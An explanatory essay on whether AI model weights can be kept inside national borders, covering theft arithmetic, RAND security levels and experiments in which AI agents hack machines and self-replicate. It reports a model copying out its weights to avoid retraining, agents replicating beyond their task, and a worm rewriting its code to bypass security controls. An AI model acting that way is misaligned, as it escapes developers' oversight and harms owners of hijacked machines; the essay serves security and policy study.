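# Whether AI model weights can be kept within national borders, and who is harmed when an AI system runs out of control

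## Model weights, borders and the two claims

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Developers store them as a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Two claims about AI models recur in arguments for cooperation between rival states. The first is that weights are not bound by national borders, so other countries will soon have what one country builds. The second is that an AI system that runs out of control harms its creators first, so no country gains by being reckless. Each claim can mean several things, and the evidence is much better for some of those meanings than for others.

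### What weights are, and what it takes to use them

A modern AI model is a network of simple computing units arranged in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the trained weights as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of the model.

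Answering one question with a trained model takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training, the stage that requires the most computing, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the weights. The chips use the stored numbers to compute an answer to each question.

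Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving the largest published models, or fine-tuning them (training them further for a new purpose), takes substantial computing power and expertise. They conclude that the risk of malicious use at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Someone who obtains a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of training but still needs chips to run it.

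Model weights are also only one part of a product such as ChatGPT, which combines OpenAI's models with a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful content. A copy of the weights does not include those additions. It keeps any tendency to refuse dangerous requests that the developer trained into the model, but a new owner can remove that tendency by fine-tuning.

### Three routes to another country

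The most direct route is to copy the file. Developers often allow this by publishing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Many people call such models "open source", though most of their developers do not release the training data and code. Publication cannot be undone, because people who already have the file can pass it on. If a hosting site such as Hugging Face takes the file down, that will stop many casual users, but not those who get a copy elsewhere. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, gives the example of Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to escape control by any one party.

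Weights can also be copied without the developer's consent. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights from where their owner keeps them, by an outsider, an insider or the model itself. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

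People abroad can use a model even if its weights never leave the country. With hosted access, they reach the model over the internet, through an app or their own software, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, imagines a user in a restricted country who tries to get code for a missile guidance system out of an American model, which would not require having the weights. The provider can, however, cut off hosted access, which no developer could do with weights that thousands of people had downloaded. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Rozenshtein explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

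Distillation, the least visible of the routes, means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It can also be done across a border through hosted access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The student's weights differ from the teacher's, it picks up only some of the teacher's abilities, and its developer still needs a model to start from. According to Bengio and colleagues, DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning its V3 model on outputs of its own R1 model, not counting the cost of pre-training V3. Despite these limits, distillation could give developers abroad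 much of a model's ability even if its weights never left the country.

### What "not bound by borders" can mean

In physical terms, the claim is that weights are easy to copy and move. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, contrasts AI with nuclear arsenals, which belong to a handful of states and sit in known places. A file has no fixed location, but whether anyone gets the chance to copy it depends on who guards it and how well.

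The legal version of the claim, that no law reaches the copy, is plainly too strong for weights that a developer still holds. Rozenshtein considers them the cleanest fit for US export controls, since they are themselves the item of technology, and the Biden administration briefly put them on the control list before President Trump rescinded the rule. Laws are much harder to enforce on a copy in foreign hands. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. Still, a copy needs machines to run on, and those machines have owners and physical locations. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests can work. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce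 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

The claim can also be a historical one, that no control has worked in practice, whatever physics and the law allow. Whether a control has worked depends on its purpose. One that holds a rival back for a year has worked if it was meant to delay the rival, but not if it was meant to prevent copying. A year is significant here, since Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

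The same model can fit some of these meanings and not others. The weights of a closed model in a guarded data centre may be physically easy to copy and covered by an export law, yet never leave the building. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) limits its claim to released weights, describing risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released". Without that condition, the claim would cover every model, including those whose weights have never been released, and would need much more evidence.

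### What counts as a runaway system

In the second claim, a runaway system is an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they do not or cannot promptly stop. The more common term is "loss of control", which has no settled meaning. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, surveyed definitions of the term for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and found no consensus that policymakers could use. They also drew on aviation, defence and nuclear safety, but this did not settle the meaning either.

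Definitions of loss of control differ mostly in how severe the situation must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a still lower threshold, the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Apollo uses a graded scale, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises. "Deviation" causes harm short of national consequences, "bounded" loss of control is severe and difficult but not impossible to contain,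 and "strict" loss of control is permanent.

A runaway system can fall anywhere on Apollo's scale. The definition is this broad because nothing at the strict end has happened, so a narrower one would leave no cases for testing the claim about creators. It excludes misuse, such as a criminal running a downloaded model to commit fraud, because the system is doing what its operator wants. It also excludes a society gradually handing its decisions over to AI, which may lose control in another sense, because no particular system has run away.

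### What "harms its creators first" can mean

"First" may mean that the harm reaches the creators before anyone else, or that they suffer most, either in amount or in proportion to what they have. "Creators" may refer to the firm that developed the system, the firm's staff, or its home country. If it refers to everyone in the country, every domestic casualty counts as support for the claim, even though most citizens had no more say in building the system than foreigners did.

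The meanings can differ widely, as this invented example shows. A firm worth $10 billion builds a system that starts deleting data on the firm's servers. Engineers stop it a week later, after it has spread through payment and hospital networks at home and abroad and done $2 billion of damage.

| Who loses | Loss | Share of the total | Loss compared with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $200 million | 10% | 2% of its $10 billion value |
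| The rest of its home country | $300 million | 15% | 0.006% of a $5 trillion economy |
| A small neighbouring country | $400 million | 20% | 4% of a $10 billion economy |
| All other countries | $1.1 billion | 55% | 0.002% of a $50 trillion economy |

The firm was harmed first and bore a tenth of the total harm. The small neighbour, which had no part in the project, lost twice as large a fraction of what it had as the firm did. If the whole home country counts as the creator, the creators' share of the harm rises to a quarter. The table leaves out the staff, who might have lost their jobs or nothing. Other figures could make the firm the worst sufferer by every measure, so the order in which the parties were harmed does not show who suffered most.

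When a firm decides whether to take such a risk, the size of its own loss matters more than the order of events. If it considers only its own interest, it will weigh the expected profit against its $200 million loss, not the full $2 billion. The other $1.8 billion is an externality, the economists' term for harm to people who didn't decide to take the risk. A risk is private if it has no externality and shared if it also falls on others.

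*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This argument does not depend on the creators being harmed first, because extinction would kill everyone. Who is harmed first and how the harm is divided matter in the very wide range of accidents that leave survivors.

The two claims are also in tension. If weights spread freely, the copy that runs out of control may be in a country that had nothing to do with making it, under an operator the developer has never heard of. That operator and anyone connected to its machines would be the first people exposed to it. The claim about creators is most plausible when a closed model runs inside its developer's own data centre, but in that case the weights have not crossed a border.

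### Which evidence can test which claim

Engineering analysis of file sizes, network speeds and security can establish how easily model weights can be copied across borders, and experiments with AI agents can establish whether a model could copy itself to another computer. Evidence of how often weights have actually got away has to come from the record of where models and their abilities have spread, and of what export controls achieved. That record is lopsided, because published models leave public traces but a successful theft may never be discovered. The most direct evidence of how a runaway system affects its creators comes from the AI incidents of 2026. In one, described by Tech Policy Press, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered an outside company's internal systems. Such incidents can show whom a runaway system harms first, but they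 are a weak guide to how the losses from a disaster would be divided. Older accidents that crossed borders offer larger losses and a longer record of who paid, if the analogy with AI holds. Payment is worth studying separately from damage, because Tran (2026) finds that the rules on compensation and liability for AI harms across borders are still underdeveloped. Economic models can show when a developer that bears only part of the harm would take the risk anyway, but the results depend on the models' assumptions. Government statements are evidence of what governments believe or want their rivals to believe.

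## How hard it is to keep a file of weights from being copied

The weights of a leading AI model form an unusually large file, so unauthorised copying is easier to detect or prevent. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, observed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that leading models already needed terabytes of storage (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes). But a fast connection can carry a terabyte in a few hours, so the file's size offers little protection unless its owner also restricts how much data can leave.

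### How long the copying takes

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), takes up 2 terabytes. Quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, shrinks the file but makes the model's answers somewhat worse. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 500 gigabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes every second, so a thief could copy the full file in about 4.4 hours or the smaller one in 67 minutes, and could finish overnight while the office was empty.

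Suppose the owner lets the server send out no more than 40 gigabytes a day. The full file would take 50 days to leave, and the smaller one 12.5 days. A service that only produces text could work within this limit, since a page of 500 English words takes up about 3 kilobytes and 40 gigabytes is enough for some 13 million pages. Pictures, sound and video take up far more space, so a company that sells them would need a higher limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) says that the data centres that run models often have to move hundreds of gigabytes a day. At 400 gigabytes a day, the full file would take five days to leave and the smaller one 30 hours.

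The limit slows the copying but doesn't stop it. The thief has to stay active inside the network for longer, and each extra day gives staff and monitoring software another chance to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this. If the defender has a fixed probability *p* of detecting the theft on any given day, and the transfer takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table applies the formula to the trillion-weight model, using two daily detection rates chosen only as examples.

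| | 16 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 2 terabytes | 500 gigabytes |
| Time at 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| Time at 40 gigabytes a day | 50 days | 12.5 days |
| Chance of finishing unnoticed at 40 gigabytes a day, if *p* is 5% | 8% | 53% |
| Chance of finishing unnoticed at 40 gigabytes a day, if *p* is 1% | 60% | 88% |

Quantisation cuts the time a thief needs to copy the weights out under a limit on outgoing data by three quarters. How much that matters depends on how good the monitoring is. With a 5% chance of detection each day, shrinking the file turns a theft that would probably fail into one that succeeds about half the time. With a 1% chance, the thief is more likely than not to succeed with either the full file or the smaller one. Limiting outgoing data therefore does little without close monitoring of the network, which in turn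 does little if the whole file can leave overnight.

Research on both stealing weights and preventing their theft is recent. Brown and colleagues estimate that compression designed for theft, rather than for everyday use, could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a scheme for checking a server's outgoing answers would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, conclude that such checks can reduce leaks through a server's answers but not eliminate them, and some slow leaks went undetected in their tests.

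Slowing a theft helps the model's owner even if nobody catches the thief, because models go out of date. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if a leak takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the copy is complete. If closed models lead open-weight ones by less than a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, a theft lasting 200 days would use up more than half of that lead.

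These calculations only cover data leaving over a network. Two terabytes also fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a limit on network traffic doesn't stop an employee from walking out with one. Nor does it protect a second copy on a less carefully guarded machine. RAND therefore recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of systems where they can control and monitor access.

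### What a thief needs to run the copy

The 500-gigabyte version of the model fits in the memory of a single server. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes, has 1,128 gigabytes in total. That leaves more than 600 gigabytes for the conversations the model is working on. The 2-terabyte version would need two such servers and would leave only about 250 gigabytes free. A university, a medium-sized company or almost any government could own equipment on this scale.

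According to RAND, a thief who has stolen a model's weights needs only two other things to misuse them: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect. The architecture is much smaller than the weights and harder to keep secret, and a thief might even be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

Running a model becomes expensive only with many users. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At half a cent, generating ten 500-word pages a day for one person costs about 3 cents a day. Doing the same for ten million people would cost around $330,000 a day, or $120 million a year. Prices have changed since then, and an AI agent working on a long task processes far more text than a person chatting, but a mass service still costs vastly more to run than a model for private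 use.

One or two servers might be enough for a foreign intelligence agency that wants a model to help its hackers. A foreign company that wanted to compete with the model's developer, or anyone who wanted to train a successor, would need data centres full of chips. Rules on the export of chips could therefore hinder competitors and the training of successors much more than they hinder the intelligence agency.

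Training a successor also takes know-how that the weights only partly reveal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's 2024 study, examines how developers might protect their techniques as well as their files. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so these techniques are valuable. They are also much harder to protect than weights, since a limit of 40 gigabytes a day does not stop one engineer from explaining an idea to another. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and its researchers' memories.

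### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 study is the founding analysis in this area, and later work mostly uses its vocabulary. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists, security staff at leading AI companies and specialists in insider threats. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways in which an attacker might get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories:

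- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- gaining access to data or networks that are hard to reach
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through the supply chain
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion

Attackers had already used the vast majority of these attack methods in the real world, though not necessarily against AI companies. Strong defences against one category of attack don't make up for weak defences against another. For example, a developer with excellent software defences can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a careless supplier.

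RAND then divided attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the resources and skill behind them. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so an intelligence agency might run hundreds of routine operations at OC4 and a handful at OC5, where it puts its best people and tools on a single target. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number.

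| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication, internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
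| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, isolated storage, four independent layers |
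| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND's definitions say that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attacks in question, but for SL5 they say only that someone could plausibly claim this. Most of the analysis assumes a foreign government working in secret. RAND warns that developers will find it significantly harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets on their own soil.

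The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation at OC5. They argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered these an extremely useful safeguard that would barely affect legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and severely harmful to that work. The arithmetic for the trillion-weight model suggests one reason both sides could be partly right. A tight limit is easy for a text service to work within but very hard for one that produces video, and it doesn't stop thefts that don't use the network.

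Experts agreed much more about insiders, whom they generally saw as a significant source of risk. They also strongly backed confidential computing, which uses hardware features to protect data while a chip is processing it. In mid-2024 RAND considered the technology promising but not yet ready for everyday use.

### Where the leading developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, judges the security of the leading AI companies to be broadly equivalent to SL3. At that level, they can expect to hold off organised criminals but not the better-resourced state operations. The essay credits Anthropic with some SL4 measures, such as letting only pre-approved software run on employees' devices. Anthropic also limits the data that can leave its sensitive systems, but it enforces the limit through the network, whereas SL4 calls for hardware. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI is taking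 similar steps, but it has published less detail. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, presented their 2025 scheme as a way to move from SL3 to SL4, which is consistent with the essay's assessment.

Anthropic uses a scale of AI Safety Levels, whose third level, ASL-3, is defined differently from RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, states that ASL-3 should protect weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has persistent access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand disgruntled employees, so ASL-3 seems to fall somewhat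 short of it on insiders, although Anthropic goes beyond it in other ways.

Anthropic limits outgoing data, which it says makes stealing several terabytes of weights slower and easier to detect. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report, relays Anthropic's statement that no leading developer, itself included, is yet secure against state attackers. Anthropic also expects protecting weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at several providers, some with less mature security than others. AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as developers make it harder to obtain a model's abilities through hosted access, for instance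 by blocking distillation and checking customers' identities more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

Some outsiders doubt that Anthropic meets even its own standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, points out that the company promised protection against corporate espionage teams. The post interprets this as including teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services. A spy who works for the company that runs the servers is much harder to stop than one who has to break in. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because developers keep the details of their defences secret, for good reason. In the August report, for example, Anthropic listed ten security controls and blacked out the caveats on six of them.

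So far, security failures at these companies have been easier to document in the systems around the weights than in the protection of the weights themselves. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a restricted release, and had access to the model for about two weeks, but they did not get the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also mentions that a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and that Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in 2026. These lapses don't show that anyone could have reached the weights, but they are a reason for caution in assuming that every other part of a company is as well defended as its list of controls suggests.

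### What the highest level would cost

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, its highest security level, was "currently not possible". It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. RAND avoided measures that would need fundamentally new research, but some of the necessary equipment still did not exist. It thought developers would probably need help from the national security community.

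Weights are hard to protect partly because a company earns money from a model by connecting it to customers. At SL5, weights that are not serving customers sit on a network with no outside connection, and even authorised users cannot carry large amounts of data out of the room. Everyone who enters is supervised. The company has to make its own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source. If an important system breaks down, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault, because security takes priority over keeping the service running. Some of these changes affect the design of the data centre and could take years.

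RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would disrupt work most. Some insisted that a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Others considered that unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Restricted software that lets researchers use the weights without being able to copy them would ease the conflict considerably.

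Security is harder still if a developer also wants to keep its methods secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe measures for the upper levels that include shielded rooms, government-standard vetting of staff and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to disrupt work more than guarding weights does, because the methods are part of nearly everything researchers say and write to one another. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that proposals that ignore such disruption will lead only to more inertia, and it recommends asking employees how stricter rules would affect the work they want to do.

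Anthropic has begun to measure how much productivity it would lose under stricter security. Its *Previous goals* describes a plan to simulate its main work under "extreme security practices" on a very small scale, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical controls. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company postponed the first phase in May 2026 to concentrate on more general security improvements, and said that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss, but it had not concentrated on the physical controls. It now plans to run some models for inference in isolated environments in the near future. The roadmap's update gives no figure for the lost productivity.

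Anthropic aims to broadly harden its systems by July 2027, but it considers it plausible that its AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. A model with that ability would be worth far more to a foreign government than today's models.

A developer could make its most sensitive models easier to protect by not offering them to the public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with the models that companies use internally and defending them against at least OC4. These models may be the most capable and may lack the usual safeguards. A tight limit on outgoing data would cause less trouble for an internal model, because it doesn't have to serve millions of outside users. This is probably the most favourable case for a government that wants to keep a particular model inside its borders, though the developer would have to give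 up the revenue from selling access.

### Why the success rate of theft is unknown

Engineering analysis can estimate how much a theft would cost and how long it would take, but not how often thieves succeed. RAND's scores don't measure that either. The researchers rated how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, using a rough average of expert opinion. Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. The experts also agreed much less about the strongest attackers, OC4 and OC5, than about weaker ones, and the strongest matter most for theft by a foreign state.

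The risk of theft also depends on the number of attempts, which even an accurate score for one operation doesn't measure. An attack with a 1% chance of success, tried 100 times independently, has a 63% chance of working at least once. RAND defines OC4 by operations that the leading institutions can carry out more than 100 times a year. These operations are spread over many kinds of target, and nobody outside the agencies concerned knows how many are aimed at AI developers.

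The public record is a poor guide to how often weights are stolen, because the most capable attackers are the least likely to appear in it. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND did count at least one leading model that had irreversibly leaked by 2024, but that leak was public. Bengio and colleagues reported at the end of 2025 that no theft had been confirmed, which is what one would expect if the defences had held or if a competent intelligence service had taken a copy and kept quiet about it.

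## Experiments in which AI agents copy models to other computers

RAND's analysis covers theft by people, but a model might also copy itself. Researchers have tested this with AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands and work through long tasks without a person approving each step. To succeed, the agent has to gain control of another machine, transfer the weights, install the software that runs them and get the copy to answer questions.

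### Testing the parts separately

In an early experiment at Fudan University in China, two open-weight models made running copies of themselves on a separate filesystem. An online post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, gives success rates of 50% for Llama 3.1 70B and 90% for Qwen2.5 72B, but notes gaps in the statistics. Copying to a separate filesystem is also much easier than copying to a stranger's server.

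In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided the problem into parts. Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, tested four abilities that a model would need to spread without human help:

- obtaining resources, such as rented computing power
- exfiltrating model weights
- replicating onto new hardware
- persisting there for a long time

RepliBench, a 2025 paper, tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time. The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers, and to set up copies that would keep running.

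The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds about 7% of the time can reach 50%. AISI cautioned that even a model that passed every part might fail at the whole task. A model with a 50% chance of completing each of four steps, for example, would complete all four in about 6% of attempts.

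### The Palisade study

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, combined breaking in and copying in its experiments. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a single instruction to break into a target machine and install a working copy of a model there. In most runs, the agent's machine and the target were isolated compartments on one server. The agent had to find the target's weakness and choose how to transfer the files without human help. The researchers counted a run as a success if the copy answered a question.

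The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models are closed and could not do that, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to copy instead.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
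| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The study's headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which makes a large difference for GPT-5.4 because it refused more than half the time. Excluding refusals gives a better measure of ability, and Air and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent and depended on the wording of the request. But the samples are small. With 36 runs, GPT-5.4's true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 50%, so its tie with the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B may be a coincidence.

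Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, almost entirely because the newer model was much better at moving and installing a large model. The targets were so easy to hack that Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 of its runs, which left little room for improvement at breaking in. But it transferred the weights in only eight runs and got the copy working in two. Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of the 36 runs in which it didn't refuse. Engineers move and install models every day and want AI agents to do it for them, so developers will probably keep improving this ability without aiming at self-replication.

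The developers now give replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy at first required stricter safeguards for models that could replicate, but the 2026 version no longer lists replication among the thresholds for ASL-3. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

### A chain of copies through four countries

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In the laboratory, copies of Qwen3.5-122B from earlier runs attacked a second target and succeeded 9% of the time, excluding refusals, compared with 19% at the first step. At a third step the rate was 6%.

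For a more realistic test, the researchers rented four machines from three cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine and gave it one instruction. The model broke into the American machine, copied its own weights there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to the one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have attacked another machine.

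Nothing in the network blocked the copies at any of the three borders. The agent used the same instruction at every step, and copying to a server in another country was no different for it from copying to one in the next room. If the machines had belonged to strangers, stopping the copies would have been harder than making them, because several companies would have had to cooperate under the laws of four countries. None of the machines was in China, where Alibaba developed the model, so if the copies had done damage, Alibaba and China would not have been the first harmed.

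But the chain is not evidence that closed weights would escape, because Qwen's weights were already available to anyone in all four countries. In some of the laboratory runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. A closed model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's data centre, and none of Palisade's runs tested that step.

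The chain is also a single success, so it does not show how often such a chain would work. If each step succeeded a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B's attempts did against the first laboratory target, only one chain in 27 would complete three steps without a failure. An agent that can try again, or try many machines at once, would do better, so a low success rate would slow such a system but might not stop it.

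### Easy targets and large files

Most of the criticism was that the test was too easy. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes an expert who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues accept much of this. Each target had one planted weakness that was easy to exploit, and none had the defences of a well-run company. The researchers also told the agent where the target was. Outside the laboratory, the agent would have to find a machine that was reachable, vulnerable and had suitable chips, and they think this search is probably the main obstacle.

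Two outside experts commented in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the system "a worm with a planner attached". Worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, have been around for decades. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks than about a model roaming the internet. He thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently copy itself this way because it needs too much computing power.

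A company that monitors its network would probably also notice the transfer, because Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, thousands of times more than an ordinary worm. In the study, Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle, but point out that the agents transferred the weights in several different ways and that companies that work with AI routinely move large models. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to discover an intruder.

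The ten-day figure is weak support for this reply because it comes from ordinary break-ins, in which the intruder usually tries to stay hidden and may not move much data. The point about routine transfers is stronger, because the machines with the chips to run the model are mostly in places where files this large are common. A 119-gigabyte file would stand out on an office network, but offices rarely have those chips.

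A further objection is that the researchers told the agents to replicate. The study therefore measures whether a model can copy itself, not whether it would try to do so against its operators' wishes, as a runaway system might.

Evidence is mixed on whether models would try to copy themselves. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

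*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents on realistic jobs without directly telling them to replicate. More than half copied themselves under operational pressure, but they did so on computing clusters that the researchers had given them. An agent that starts too many copies on its employer's machines may waste money and disrupt other services, but it has not broken into anyone else's machines, and the employer can still switch the cluster off.

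### Later tests

The next large test made spreading easier in one respect, because not every infected machine had to run the model. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small household-type devices. When the worm captured a machine with a suitable chip, it installed an open-weight model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to that model.

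Over 15 trials of seven days each, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. No company could have stopped the worm by cutting off access to a hosted model, since the model ran entirely on captured machines. The worm also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. The agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls inside the test environment, although the researchers had not told it to modify itself.

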